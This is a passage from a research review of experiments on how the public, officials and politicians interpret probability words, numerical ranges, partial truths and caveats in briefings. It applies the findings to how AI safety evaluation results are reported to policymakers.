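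The group also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a story on the labour market saw the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or with "between 3.7% and 4.1%" added. In the final sample of 1,531 people, those who saw the range found the figure slightly more uncertain (*d* = 0.19) but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. Participants had chosen to take part, about three-quarters were men, and they already thought highly of the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in the source, while saying only that uncertainty existed could lower both.

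Most of these texts were about present or past facts, and van der Bles and colleagues say that people may find uncertainty about the future harder. A minister could also react quite differently from someone reading a news story about unemployment. She has to make a choice, defend it in public and risk being blamed for it, and she may resent an adviser who won't give her a single figure.

### Decisions made with and without a probability

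Understanding a number and trusting it are useful only if they improve the decision. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, tested whether uncertainty estimates do this, using a task with the same structure as the official's problem. In *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, participants in three experiments played the manager of a road maintenance company in winter. On each of 120 trials, they saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and decided whether to pay for salt. If they didn't and the roads froze, they faced a penalty much larger than the cost of the salt.

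Under the threshold rule, if salting costs a sixth of the penalty, for example, the manager should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above about 17%. She can't tell from a forecast low of 1°C alone whether the chance is that high. Some participants saw only the temperature, while others also saw an estimate of the uncertainty, a recommendation to salt or not, or both.

Participants who had the uncertainty estimate made better decisions, salting more often when it was worth the money and less often when it wasn't. They also trusted the forecast more. The recommendation alone did not help, but the recommendation and the estimate together gave the best results. Even with the estimate, participants' choices earned less than the best possible ones would have. The results suggest that institutes' advice to ministers may work better when it includes the probability.

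False alarms are a concern for anyone who issues warnings at low probabilities. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used the salting task with a decision aid that was wrong more often for some participants than for others. The 354 participants were psychology students who took part for course credit and a chance of prize money, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). More false alarms reduced trust and compliance, but slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and the quality of decisions. Someone who knows that the chance was 20% has less reason to feel misled when nothing happens.

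Students with no training in meteorology could use probabilities to decide whether to salt roads, which is encouraging for officials. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds reports three more salting studies that tested whether everyone benefits equally. In this research, people who were very poor with numbers gained little from the probabilities, but their decisions were no worse.

Participants in the salting task had an important advantage over government officials, because they learned the outcome of each decision before making the next. After fifty nights, a manager has a sense of how much weight to give a 20% chance of ice. A minister may decide on a potentially dangerous AI model only two or three times in her career, and if she blocks one, she will probably never find out whether it would have caused harm.

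Joslyn and her colleagues also found that some people misread a range as two firm forecasts. When shown an upper and a lower value for a single temperature, they took the upper value to be the daytime high and the lower value to be the overnight low.

The invented AI finding has the same weakness. An official who reads "6% to 44%" might conclude that the model succeeds 6% of the time against strong networks and 44% against weak ones, or that the figures are for beginners and experts. Both readings are plausible, since a briefing could reasonably include such figures, but both are wrong. The range is an estimate of one success rate on one network, and evaluators could prevent these misreadings by adding a sentence that says so.

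### Words that recommend an action

Two phrases can convey the same probability but push a reader towards different decisions. "There is some chance that the treatment will help" and "it is doubtful that the treatment will help" could both describe a probability of 30%, but the first makes the reader think about the treatment working and the second about it failing. Teigen and Brun (1999) call this property directionality in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*. In one of their experiments, students had to advise a friend on whether to try a costly migraine treatment after hearing doctors' opinions of its chances. Those who heard a positive phrase were much more likely to recommend the treatment than those who heard a negative one, although both groups interpreted the phrases as similar probabilities.

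*Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions* (Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten, 2003) describes Teigen and Brun's explanation, which is that some phrases make readers think of reasons why an event will happen and others make them think of reasons why it won't. Kent had noticed the problem decades earlier. In a footnote, he admits that calling an important event with a 30% chance "improbable" would probably give a much more negative impression than the analyst intended, and he suggests using a few more words.

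Evaluators face the same choice when they describe a small risk, and may make it for style. "There is some chance that the model would help a novice attack a hospital" encourages the official to picture the attack and makes a restriction seem natural. "It is doubtful that the model would" encourages her to think of the obstacles.

An official who read either sentence would give about the right number if asked. The wording changes how much weight she gives the finding without changing what she believes about it.

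Readers who infer a recommendation from a probability phrase may not be making an error. Advisers often do say "some chance" when they favour acting and "doubtful" when they don't, so a reader who notices this learns something true about what the adviser thinks. This is a problem in government, where the adviser is supposed to supply the probability and leave the choice to the official. Teigen and Brun's students were also advising an imaginary friend and had no reason to suspect the doctors of an agenda. A minister who has worked with an institute for years, and knows that it tends to favour restrictions, might discount its "some chance". She might also do so when the report's author didn't intend the phrase as a recommendation.

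## Experiments on worst cases and on true but partial statements

Evaluators can avoid probability words by reporting what a model "can" or "could" do. Such a statement is true if the model succeeds even once, so it feels safe to write. But readers still have to guess how often the model succeeds, and several experiments suggest that they will guess too high.

### What "can" happen

Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, studied how people talk about results that vary, such as laptop battery life. People who know how long the batteries in a batch lasted, and must say how long such a battery "can" last, tend to choose the longest time, although hardly any battery reached it. They are using "can" to give an upper limit, but people who hear that something can happen believe it is probable.

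The word "possible" causes the same problem. According to *A pragmatic view of verbal probabilities* (2013), people typically take it to mean a probability of about 40% to 50%. If an evaluator calls an attack "possible" because it worked in 1 run out of 20, a typical reader will overestimate the success rate by a factor of eight to ten.

Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, found that people making predictions favoured outcomes from the middle of the range over extreme ones, though they still overestimated how likely those middle outcomes were. An evaluator who has to say what she expects from a model may therefore well describe a typical run, while a report template with the wording "describe what the model could do" may lead her to describe the best one.

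Juanchich and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people used "unlikely" for values above the highest one in the data, although the word usually means a probability of 10% to 40%. An evaluator who has seen no successes in 60 runs might use "unlikely" in the same way. The true success rate is then probably below 5%, but her readers will assume it is much higher.

The effect may be stronger for harms. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, by Filkukova and Teigen, reports five experiments on products such as cosmetics and drugs. People thought side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than intended benefits that "can" happen. If officials read as consumers do, they will think "the model can help attackers" describes a more common event than "the model can help defenders", even when the evidence for the two is equal. A reasonable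 worst case for a pandemic or a hacked hospital also states what can happen, so readers may likewise mistake it for a forecast.

### Severe outcomes and the same word

Readers also interpret a probability word differently depending on the event it describes. In 2011 the psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner reported three experiments on how people interpret such words in descriptions of environmental risks. Participants took the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome was more severe. Earlier studies of this *severity effect* were hard to interpret because severe events also tend to be rarer than mild ones, so Harris and Corner designed their experiments to separate severity from rarity.

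One explanation is that readers lean towards the safer error, since underestimating a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it. In 2006, Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert suggested another, that readers suspect the speaker of being tactful. A doctor who says that a patient will "possibly" go deaf may be softening bad news, so the patient assumes the risk is higher than the word implies. An official might likewise read a finding as worse than stated if she thinks an institute is being polite about a company because it depends on that company for access to models. That inference would be sensible if she were right about the institute.

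An official who leans towards the safer error when using the action threshold counts the severity twice. Suppose the loss from delay is 100 and the possible loss from release is 2,000, which makes the threshold 5%. The evaluators write "very unlikely" and mean 4%, so the expected loss from release is 80 and the official should release the model. But because the possible outcome is a hospital attack, she reads the phrase as 8%, calculates an expected loss of 160 and delays. The 2,000 already included how much worse a hospital attack is than a defaced website. Giving the probability as a number would prevent this error, because she would have no phrase to interpret.

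### Probability neglect

Some people may understand a small probability perfectly well and then ignore it because the outcome is frightening. The best-known evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. These are the median answers:

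| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance of the shock rose from 1% to 99%, the price people would pay to avoid it rose only from $7 to $10. This is hard to defend as caution. Someone who would pay only $10 to avoid an almost certain shock doesn't think it a catastrophe, so $7 is far too much to pay to avoid a 1% chance of it.

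Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, named this pattern *probability neglect* in a 2002 article. He argued that it helps explain why people demand strong government action against vivid but improbable dangers. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water, and found that when the risk was ten times higher, the amount they would pay rose by far less than a factor of ten.

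The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, because one of the original experiments failed to replicate. Rottenstreich and Hsee had also offered people a hypothetical choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most chose the money when both were certain, but most chose the kiss when each prize had only a 1% chance. The replication project Many Labs 2 repeated this experiment in many laboratories in 2018. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in the open-science group FORRT's record of replications, lists the result as a failure. The effect was tiny and in the opposite direction (*d* = −0.08). If half the participants had chosen the kiss when it was certain, about 47% would have chosen it when it was unlikely.

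That replication did not include the shocks, and dread may work differently from desire. *Money does not stink* reports an experiment with real consequences, in which participants gambled with either money or unpleasant smells. The researchers matched each smell to the sum the participant would pay to avoid it. Participants still responded less to the probabilities when gambling with smells than with money.

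It seems reasonable to conclude from this evidence that people respond less to probability when an outcome is unpleasant in itself, but not that they ignore probability altogether. A bad smell is also very different from an attack on a hospital. Even if an official would delay at both a 1% and a 10% probability, that doesn't establish probability neglect, because a low threshold for action could justify both decisions. The case for neglect is stronger if the official would also pay nearly the same for a measure at either probability, as the participants did with the shock.

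### What a sceptical reader should infer from silence

All the errors so far concern what the text says, but officials also have to interpret what it leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published theories in 1981 of what a buyer should infer from a seller's silence. In these theories, the seller knows the product's quality and can prove it at no cost, and she may keep quiet but can't lie.

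Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would pay 50, so every seller with quality above 50 would do better to prove it. Buyers would then realise that the silent sellers average only 25, so every seller above 25 would want to prove their quality too. The same reasoning repeats at 12.5 and below, until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked for AI, an official could treat any missing test result as a bad one, and companies would publish almost everything without a law to make them.

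Unravelling fails if the reader can't tell whether the sender has anything to disclose. Suppose half of all companies never ran the test. A company with a poor score can then hide among them, and by the same arithmetic as before, every company scoring below about 41 would stay silent. The correct estimate for a silent company is also about 41, so an official who assumed the worst would be unfair to many silent companies. She can do better by asking each company whether it ran the test, if companies have to answer truthfully.

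The theory also holds only if readers are as sceptical as it assumes, which Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In their game, the sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number, earning more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess. If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender said nothing.

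Senders disclosed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, so senders gained by withholding. For example, if a receiver guesses 2.5 after a silence, the sender does better by hiding a 1 or a 2. Jin and colleagues also found that senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so senders had good reason to expect withholding to work.

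The receivers kept making this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback, which officials seldom get. A policy article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when information is not disclosed, but policymakers are themselves in the customers' position when they read AI test results.

### True answers that mislead

Senders who don't want to stay silent can mislead with a statement that is true but partial. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this *paltering*, the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. Paltering is deliberate, but the writer of a hurried briefing can create the same false impression unintentionally.

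In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer. The land was worth much more for commercial use than for housing. The buyers, who were secretly working for the researchers, always planned commercial development. Each student asked the buyer directly about these plans. Some buyers told the truth about them, others lied, and the rest instead made a true statement about their past, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before".

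| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Average price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after sellers learned the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The misleading answer worked about as well as the lie, and the small differences between their results were not statistically significant. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. The sellers had asked the right question, so an official who does the same can still be misled if they don't notice that the reply answers a different question.

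In a later experiment, 98 pairs of participants negotiated online as buyer and seller. When researchers told buyers to palter, 83% of sellers wrongly expected the buyer to build housing, compared with 38% when researchers told buyers to be honest. The second figure is high partly because a fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway. Afterwards, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers rated it at 2.8. A developer's staff could therefore sincerely believe they had been open with a minister who felt deceived on learning what they had left out.

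A Harvard investigation has since concluded that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her collaborators report the sources of their data, three of the four co-authors say that she was involved in collecting data only for a survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. The two land experiments don't depend on that survey. However, their participants were students and online volunteers with a few dollars at stake, and an official with expert advisers may be harder to mislead.

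### Three sentences from AI safety reports

These experiments suggest how officials might misread three common sentences. The readings below are predictions, since none of the experiments used AI reports.

"The model could enable an attack" means that in at least one set of circumstances, the model's help would be enough for an attack to succeed. It doesn't give the success rate or the test conditions. Teigen (2025) counts "a possibility" among the phrases that point towards an event happening, and "could" seems to work in the same way. A reader is therefore likely to infer that an attack is fairly probable, and may also take "enable" to mean that the attacker could not have succeeded without the model.

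In the invented finding, the sentence is as true of the older public model as of the new one. Adding only the new model's 20% would correct her idea of how often the attack works, but without the baseline comparison she would still believe that the new model made the attack possible.

Developers have explained precautions by saying, "We cannot rule out that the model would help a novice build a weapon." This means only that the evidence is too weak to exclude the possibility. The same sentence could be published by a team that had no successes in 60 trials and can't rule out a rate of 5%, a team that had none in 3,000 and can't rule out 0.1%, or a team that ran no trials and can't rule out any rate.

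Some readers will infer from a caveat, as Grice would expect, that the evaluators saw something worrying, and the severity of the outcome will further raise their estimates of its likelihood. Others may skip a caveat they have read too often, as Kent feared with "possible". Both groups need to know which rates the evidence excludes and whether the evaluators have any positive sign of danger.

"No universal jailbreak was found" means that particular testers, in the time they had, did not find a jailbreak that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Readers are likely to infer that the safeguards are secure. Like the land buyer's answer, the statement is narrower than what the official wanted to know, which was whether attackers can get past the safeguards. An attacker who wants help with one kind of attack doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

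The missing facts are how long skilled people searched and what else they found. The rule of three applies to hours as well as runs. If testers search for 300 hours and find no universal jailbreak, the true rate of discovery could still be as high as one per 100 hours. At that rate, attackers as skilled as the testers would almost certainly find one within 1,000 hours.

Suppose the same testers also found twelve narrow jailbreaks, each of which unblocked one type of request. The developer announces that testers found no universal jailbreak, and a campaign group announces that testers broke the safeguards twelve times. Both statements are true, and each omits what the other includes. An official who has learned to assume that companies withhold bad news will correctly suspect that the developer left some out. If she applies the same assumption to the campaign group, she will imagine something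 worse than twelve jailbreaks, although the fact the group omitted is reassuring. She would do better to ask both how many hours the testers spent and what each jailbreak unblocked.

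## Studies of officials and politicians reading evidence

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, online volunteers or members of the public. Officials are harder to recruit, but several research teams have reached them at military colleges and conferences. These teams have studied colonels, intelligence analysts, aid officials and mayors, but few people as senior as a minister.

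### How sure security officials are

Officials usually have a view before they read a finding, and if they are very sure of it, the finding will not change their minds much. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured how sure 1,894 security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners were of their beliefs. They were studying at four military colleges, and about three-quarters were serving officers. In most classes more than 90% took part, which limits bias from self-selection.

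Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, which produced 63,130 judgements in all. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

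Friedman scored the officials by the average squared gap between their estimate and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. An estimate of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If statements given that estimate are true 57% of the time, the average score is about 0.35. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence raised their scores by more than their knowledge lowered them.

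Officials also tended to overestimate the chances of whatever they were asked about. To test this, Friedman wrote questions in pairs. In one pair, half the officials estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two statements can't both be true, so the average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less to allow for a tie. Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them. If the excess is split evenly, asking about a possibility raised its estimated probability by about five percentage points.

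An adviser may therefore get a higher estimate by asking a minister "How likely is it that this model would help an attacker?" than by asking how likely it is that the model wouldn't help and subtracting the answer from 100%. Friedman recommends considering several possibilities together. For example, the minister could divide 100% between "no real help", "some help" and "decisive help".

### Two minutes of training

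Friedman also tried to reduce the overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 officials chosen at random read a briefing, which explained that earlier respondents had been far too sure of their answers and showed a graph of the results. They spent an average of two minutes on it. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who didn't see the briefing, and nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme estimates.

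That is a good improvement for a two-minute briefing, but a score of 0.274 is still worse than the score from answering 50% to every question. The officials also answered the questions right after reading the briefing, so the effect may not last. Longer training has improved a skill closer to interpreting a finding. According to VoxDev's *Training policymakers in econometrics*, deputy ministers in Pakistan who learned about statistical methods for identifying causes wanted more evidence of that kind and responded to it more.

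The two-minute briefing taught officials to doubt their own guesses, which isn't the same as reading a report well. Friedman advises them to treat an outcome they think unlikely as having a chance closer to 40% than 10%, and to correct other people's advice in the same way. Adjusting advice this way seems risky when it is based on a good test. If evaluators have solid grounds for a 3% estimate and the official would act at 5%, raising the estimate to near 40% would reverse a sound decision. Professional analysts also aren't always overconfident. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which were underconfident on the whole.

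### Words and numbers in a security briefing

Opponents of numerical probabilities often argue that a number makes a guess look scientific, and so encourages decision-makers to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this with 208 officials at the US National War College. The officials read invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Some saw the probabilities in words and others saw percentages. They rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

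A second group of 199 officials, at Air University, read only one version of the hostage proposal. The researchers also gave all three proposals to 1,458 American online workers.

| Group | Proposals | Change in support for acting when the briefing used numbers |
|---|---|---|
| War College officials | all three | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Air University officials | hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
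| Online workers | all three | −0.45 |

Numbers did not make any group more willing to act. The results for the two groups of officials are also more similar than the table suggests, because War College officials who read the same version of the hostage proposal also supported it 0.92 points less when it had numbers. So there is decent evidence that numbers made officials more cautious about this one proposal, but not that they do so in general.

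One possible reason is that numbers make it easier to combine probabilities. The verbal version used "likely" for the chance that the hostages were in the compound and "very likely" for the chance that soldiers could rescue them if they were. The numerical version gave 65% and 80%. An official who multiplies these gets a 52% chance of a successful rescue, barely better than even, which she might not guess from the words alone.

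Support may instead have fallen among officials who saw numbers because the percentages described a worse plan than the words did. The researchers translated "unlikely", their word for the risk of harming civilians, as 35%, but an earlier review they cite found that people typically take it to mean about 16%. On the same review's figures, "likely" and "very likely" would put the chance of a rescue at about 59%, not 52%. Friedman and colleagues say later research should find out why support fell.

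Officials who saw numbers were also keener to wait for more information. At Air University, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

Officials did worse with numbers when they had to produce the estimates themselves. War College officials who answered factual questions and made forecasts in percentages chose more extreme values than those who used a seven-word scale, and their scores were 14% worse. Most of that gap came from the worst estimators, and the better half of the officials showed no significant difference. The results support giving readers numbers if the writer has a count of test runs or a good record of estimating.

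### Evaluation results and their margins of error

When an official reads a test result, she has to combine it with what she already believed. The standard rule for this comes from Bayes' theorem. If both her belief and the test's error follow a bell curve, the weight she should give the new result is

weight = (variance of her belief) ÷ (variance of her belief + variance of the result),

where the variance is a measure of uncertainty that grows with the square of the margin of error. Suppose she expected a model to succeed 10% of the time and a test shows 20%. If she and the test are equally uncertain, the weight is one half and she should move to 15%. If the test's margin of error is twice as wide as hers, its variance is four times as large, the weight falls to one fifth and she should move only to 12%. An official who ignores the margin of error will end up at the same figure in both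 cases.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how closely 400 people followed this rule. They recruited participants at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, at the banks' headquarters and by video call. Only 21% were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level staff in government. The rest were aid officials and researchers. Participants estimated how much hypothetical programmes, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment. They then saw two new study results, with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none, and estimated again.

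Policymakers started out more optimistic than researchers and surer of their estimates, although they knew less about such programmes. All the groups seemed to be biased towards good news. When a result was better than a participant had expected, the odds that she moved her estimate more than halfway towards it roughly doubled. Participants also seemed to respond too little to the width of the confidence intervals, but this effect was significant in only one of three tests.

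Vivalt and Coville estimate how these errors would affect a typical participant who reads six studies. Her estimate would be slightly too high, as she would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points when the rule gives 4.1. She would also be considerably overconfident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2.

Participants did, however, take the intervals into account when they allocated money. In another part of the experiment, 308 of them saw real results and then divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one participant's choices. When the intervals for cash transfers extended five points on either side of the estimate instead of two, participants gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less of the money and gave research 5.7 points more. An official may therefore act on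 a wide interval even if it hardly affects her estimate, and funding more research is often a sensible response.

### Brazilian mayors and sample size

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 764 local officials in Brazil, about half of them mayors. The officials predicted how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their municipality. They then learned the result of one of four real studies, along with the study's location and sample size but no confidence interval. When they revised their predictions, they gave on average about two-thirds of the weight to their original prediction and one-third to the study, though 28% didn't change their prediction.

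The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but not enough more. The Colombian study was about eleven times as large as the Jamaican one. If sample size is all that affects precision, the ratio of the study's weight to the prediction's weight should have been about eleven times as high for the Colombian study, but it was only 1.8 times as high. An official who gave the Jamaican result a weight of 25% should have given the Colombian one about 78%, but at the observed ratio she would have given it about 38%.

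The comparison isn't perfect, because the larger studies also found smaller effects, and officials may have trusted them for that reason. Hjort and colleagues had some data to check this, and the smaller effects didn't seem to explain the difference. If officials read AI tests in the same way, they will trust 400 successes in 2,000 runs more than 4 in 20, but by much less than they should.

The Brazilian officials showed no bias towards good news, which conflicts with Vivalt and Coville's result. They judged real studies, whereas Vivalt and Coville tested for the bias with invented results. The Brazilian estimates are also imprecise, particularly for the large studies, so a modest bias could have gone unnoticed. In both experiments, good news meant that a programme worked better than expected. It's unclear what would count as good news to an official reading a safety test, since she may hope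 that the model is safe or that the test supports a restriction she already wants.

A sample size may be easier to understand than a confidence interval. In a follow-up experiment, Vivalt and Coville asked online workers to bid tokens for study results of varying precision. A perfectly rational bidder would have bid about 40 tokens for the most precise results and 5 for the least precise. The workers' bids fell from 22 to 17 when they saw 95% confidence intervals, and from 26 to 15 when they saw the equivalent sample sizes. They also bid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that contained the same information. "4 of 20 runs" may therefore convey uncertainty better than "6% to 44%", although no officials took part in the experiment.

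Learning about research can also change policy. In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818, to a 45-minute session on studies of reminder letters to taxpayers. Attending the session made a mayor's municipality 10 percentage points more likely to be sending reminders 15 to 24 months later, from a base of 32%. But the letters were cheap and uncontroversial. The session may also have worked simply by telling mayors about the letters, and the researchers accept that a plain recommendation might have worked as well.

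### Where a study comes from and who recommends it

A large study can give a precise result and still mislead an official if it was done in the wrong conditions. Nakajima (2021) asked education officials in American states and districts to choose between studies. The officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own. They had no preference between experiments and observational studies, although experiments are usually better evidence of what caused a result.

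The Brazilian officials, by contrast, gave studies from Colombia and Jamaica no more weight than studies from the United States. In a later survey, some of them said that poorer countries were more like their own municipality, while others said the United States was. Officials in both countries may care about context but disagree about what counts as similar.

A recommendation can matter more than either effect size or context. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024), policymakers chose between programmes to raise school enrolment. They would accept an estimated effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. Most such programmes raise enrolment by less than that in total. Relying on the expert may be reasonable when the expert knows about conditions the study didn't cover. It also means a minister may follow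 a trusted adviser's "I'd hold it back" whatever success rate the briefing gives.

### Evidence that conflicts with a politician's views

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues report experiments in which 954 Danish politicians looked at simple performance data on two providers of a public service and said which had done better. Some politicians saw the providers with neutral labels, while others saw one described as public and the other as private. That distinction is contentious in Danish politics, so it could give politicians a reason to dislike the correct answer.

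Baekgaard and colleagues found that politicians were more likely to misread data when the correct answer conflicted with their views on private provision. The data were simple, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the errors. The researchers expected that giving politicians more evidence would reduce the influence of their attitudes, but it increased that influence. One explanation is that more evidence gives a motivated reader more to choose from. If so, a longer briefing that includes every caveat could make it easier for politicians to find one that suits them.

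Some of the politicians' wrong survey answers may not be misreadings, since a politician may know the right answer but prefer not to endorse it. The researchers could have tested this by paying for correct answers, though politicians might not have cared about the money.

The Brazilian officials did not show this bias, and if anything gave slightly less weight to results that confirmed what they already thought. The topic probably explains much of the difference, because a Brazilian mayor can change her estimate of a childcare programme without contradicting her party, while a Danish politician who has campaigned for private provision has more at stake. Officials may respond to AI findings more like the Brazilians until parties take firm positions on AI, and more like the Danes afterwards.

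### Officials compared with the public

Officials often make the same errors as other people. According to Friedman, the online workers in the next table took the same survey as one class at the War College. The volunteers were taking part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament.

| Estimated chance that a statement is true | Actually true: officials | Actually true: online workers | Actually true: tournament volunteers |
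|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The tournament volunteers did much better, but they answered different questions and had chosen to make forecasts, so this doesn't show that they would beat officials on the same survey. Officials and online workers were about equally overconfident, although the War College officials in the 2017 study were considerably better than online workers at estimating probabilities.

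Vivalt and Coville likewise found no significant difference in bias between policymakers, aid officials, researchers and online workers, but their sample included so few policymakers that they could easily have missed a moderate one. The groups differed most clearly in their prior beliefs, with policymakers more optimistic and more certain than researchers. The experiments on students and the public are therefore probably a fair guide to the kinds of error officials make, but they don't reliably show what officials believe before they read a report.

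All these officials also worked quickly, without advisers to question or colleagues to disagree with them. Real decisions usually involve groups. Friedman cites some research in which discussion reduced individual errors and some in which it made them worse.

### No test yet with AI safety findings

There appears to be no published experiment that tests what officials understand when they read AI safety findings. The closest is a field experiment published in 2023, in which Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others gave expert information, and the researchers tracked which ones led legislators to click on links. Clicks measure interest, but they don't show whether the legislators understood what they read.

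The studies of officials also varied only some kinds of caveat, namely the format of a probability, the width of an interval, and the size and location of a study. Researchers did not give officials a result obtained with safeguards off, remove the baseline comparison for half the readers, or ask what "cannot rule out" meant. A direct test would need fairly few resources, because the same military colleges could give each official in a class one of two versions of a one-page AI finding and ask them to restate it and make a decision.

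## What happens to caveats in summaries, press releases and briefings

The officials in those experiments read texts that researchers had prepared for them, but a minister usually reads something that several people have already shortened. March and Simon's theory of uncertainty absorption predicts that caveats disappear along the way. Several teams have checked this by comparing original texts with later versions. Most of them traced medical research from the paper to the press release to the news story, all of which are public.

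### University press releases and the news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases on health-related research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and with 668 news stories. A claim counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For example, a press release might claim that wine increases the risk of cancer when the paper reported only that people who drink more wine have higher cancer rates. The researchers also looked for advice to readers that was stronger than the paper's, and for results from animals, cells or simulations presented as results about people.

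| Exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or laboratory result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The last row is the closest to the problem with AI tests. Using mice is a test condition, much like using a simulated network without defenders, and a headline can easily omit either.

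The second and third rows cover only the title and first two sentences of each press release and news story, the most prominent part of the text. Caveats missing there could have appeared further down, but a search of the full press releases found few. News stories tended to lack a caveat when the press release lacked one.

These results are correlations, and a press officer and a journalist might independently exaggerate the same tempting paper. But journalists take much of their science news from press releases, so copying probably explains a good part of the pattern. Scientists normally help to draft these press releases and approve them before the university issues them, so they could have prevented much of the loss of caveats.

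The study gives little support to any fear they may have had that a cautious press release would get no coverage. Journalists covered 57% of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Very few press releases had a caveat about cause, but those that did got, if anything, more coverage than the rest (69% against 51%).

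### Putting the caveat back

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on 312 press releases that nine British press offices sent to the researchers just before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, with words such as "might" or "linked" for correlational studies. For the second, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, which was a caveat if the study was observational. They suggested both changes for the third group and an irrelevant change of wording for the fourth. The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

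The table shows what 2,257 news stories then contained. The first two percentage columns compare the groups as the researchers assigned them, and the last two compare press releases by what they contained when the offices issued them.

| Content of the news story | Change suggested | Change not suggested | Press release had it | Press release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
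| Main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Statement or caveat about cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

In the randomised comparison, only the small difference in headlines was statistically significant. The differences in the last two columns are much larger, but they may partly reflect other differences between careful and careless press releases.

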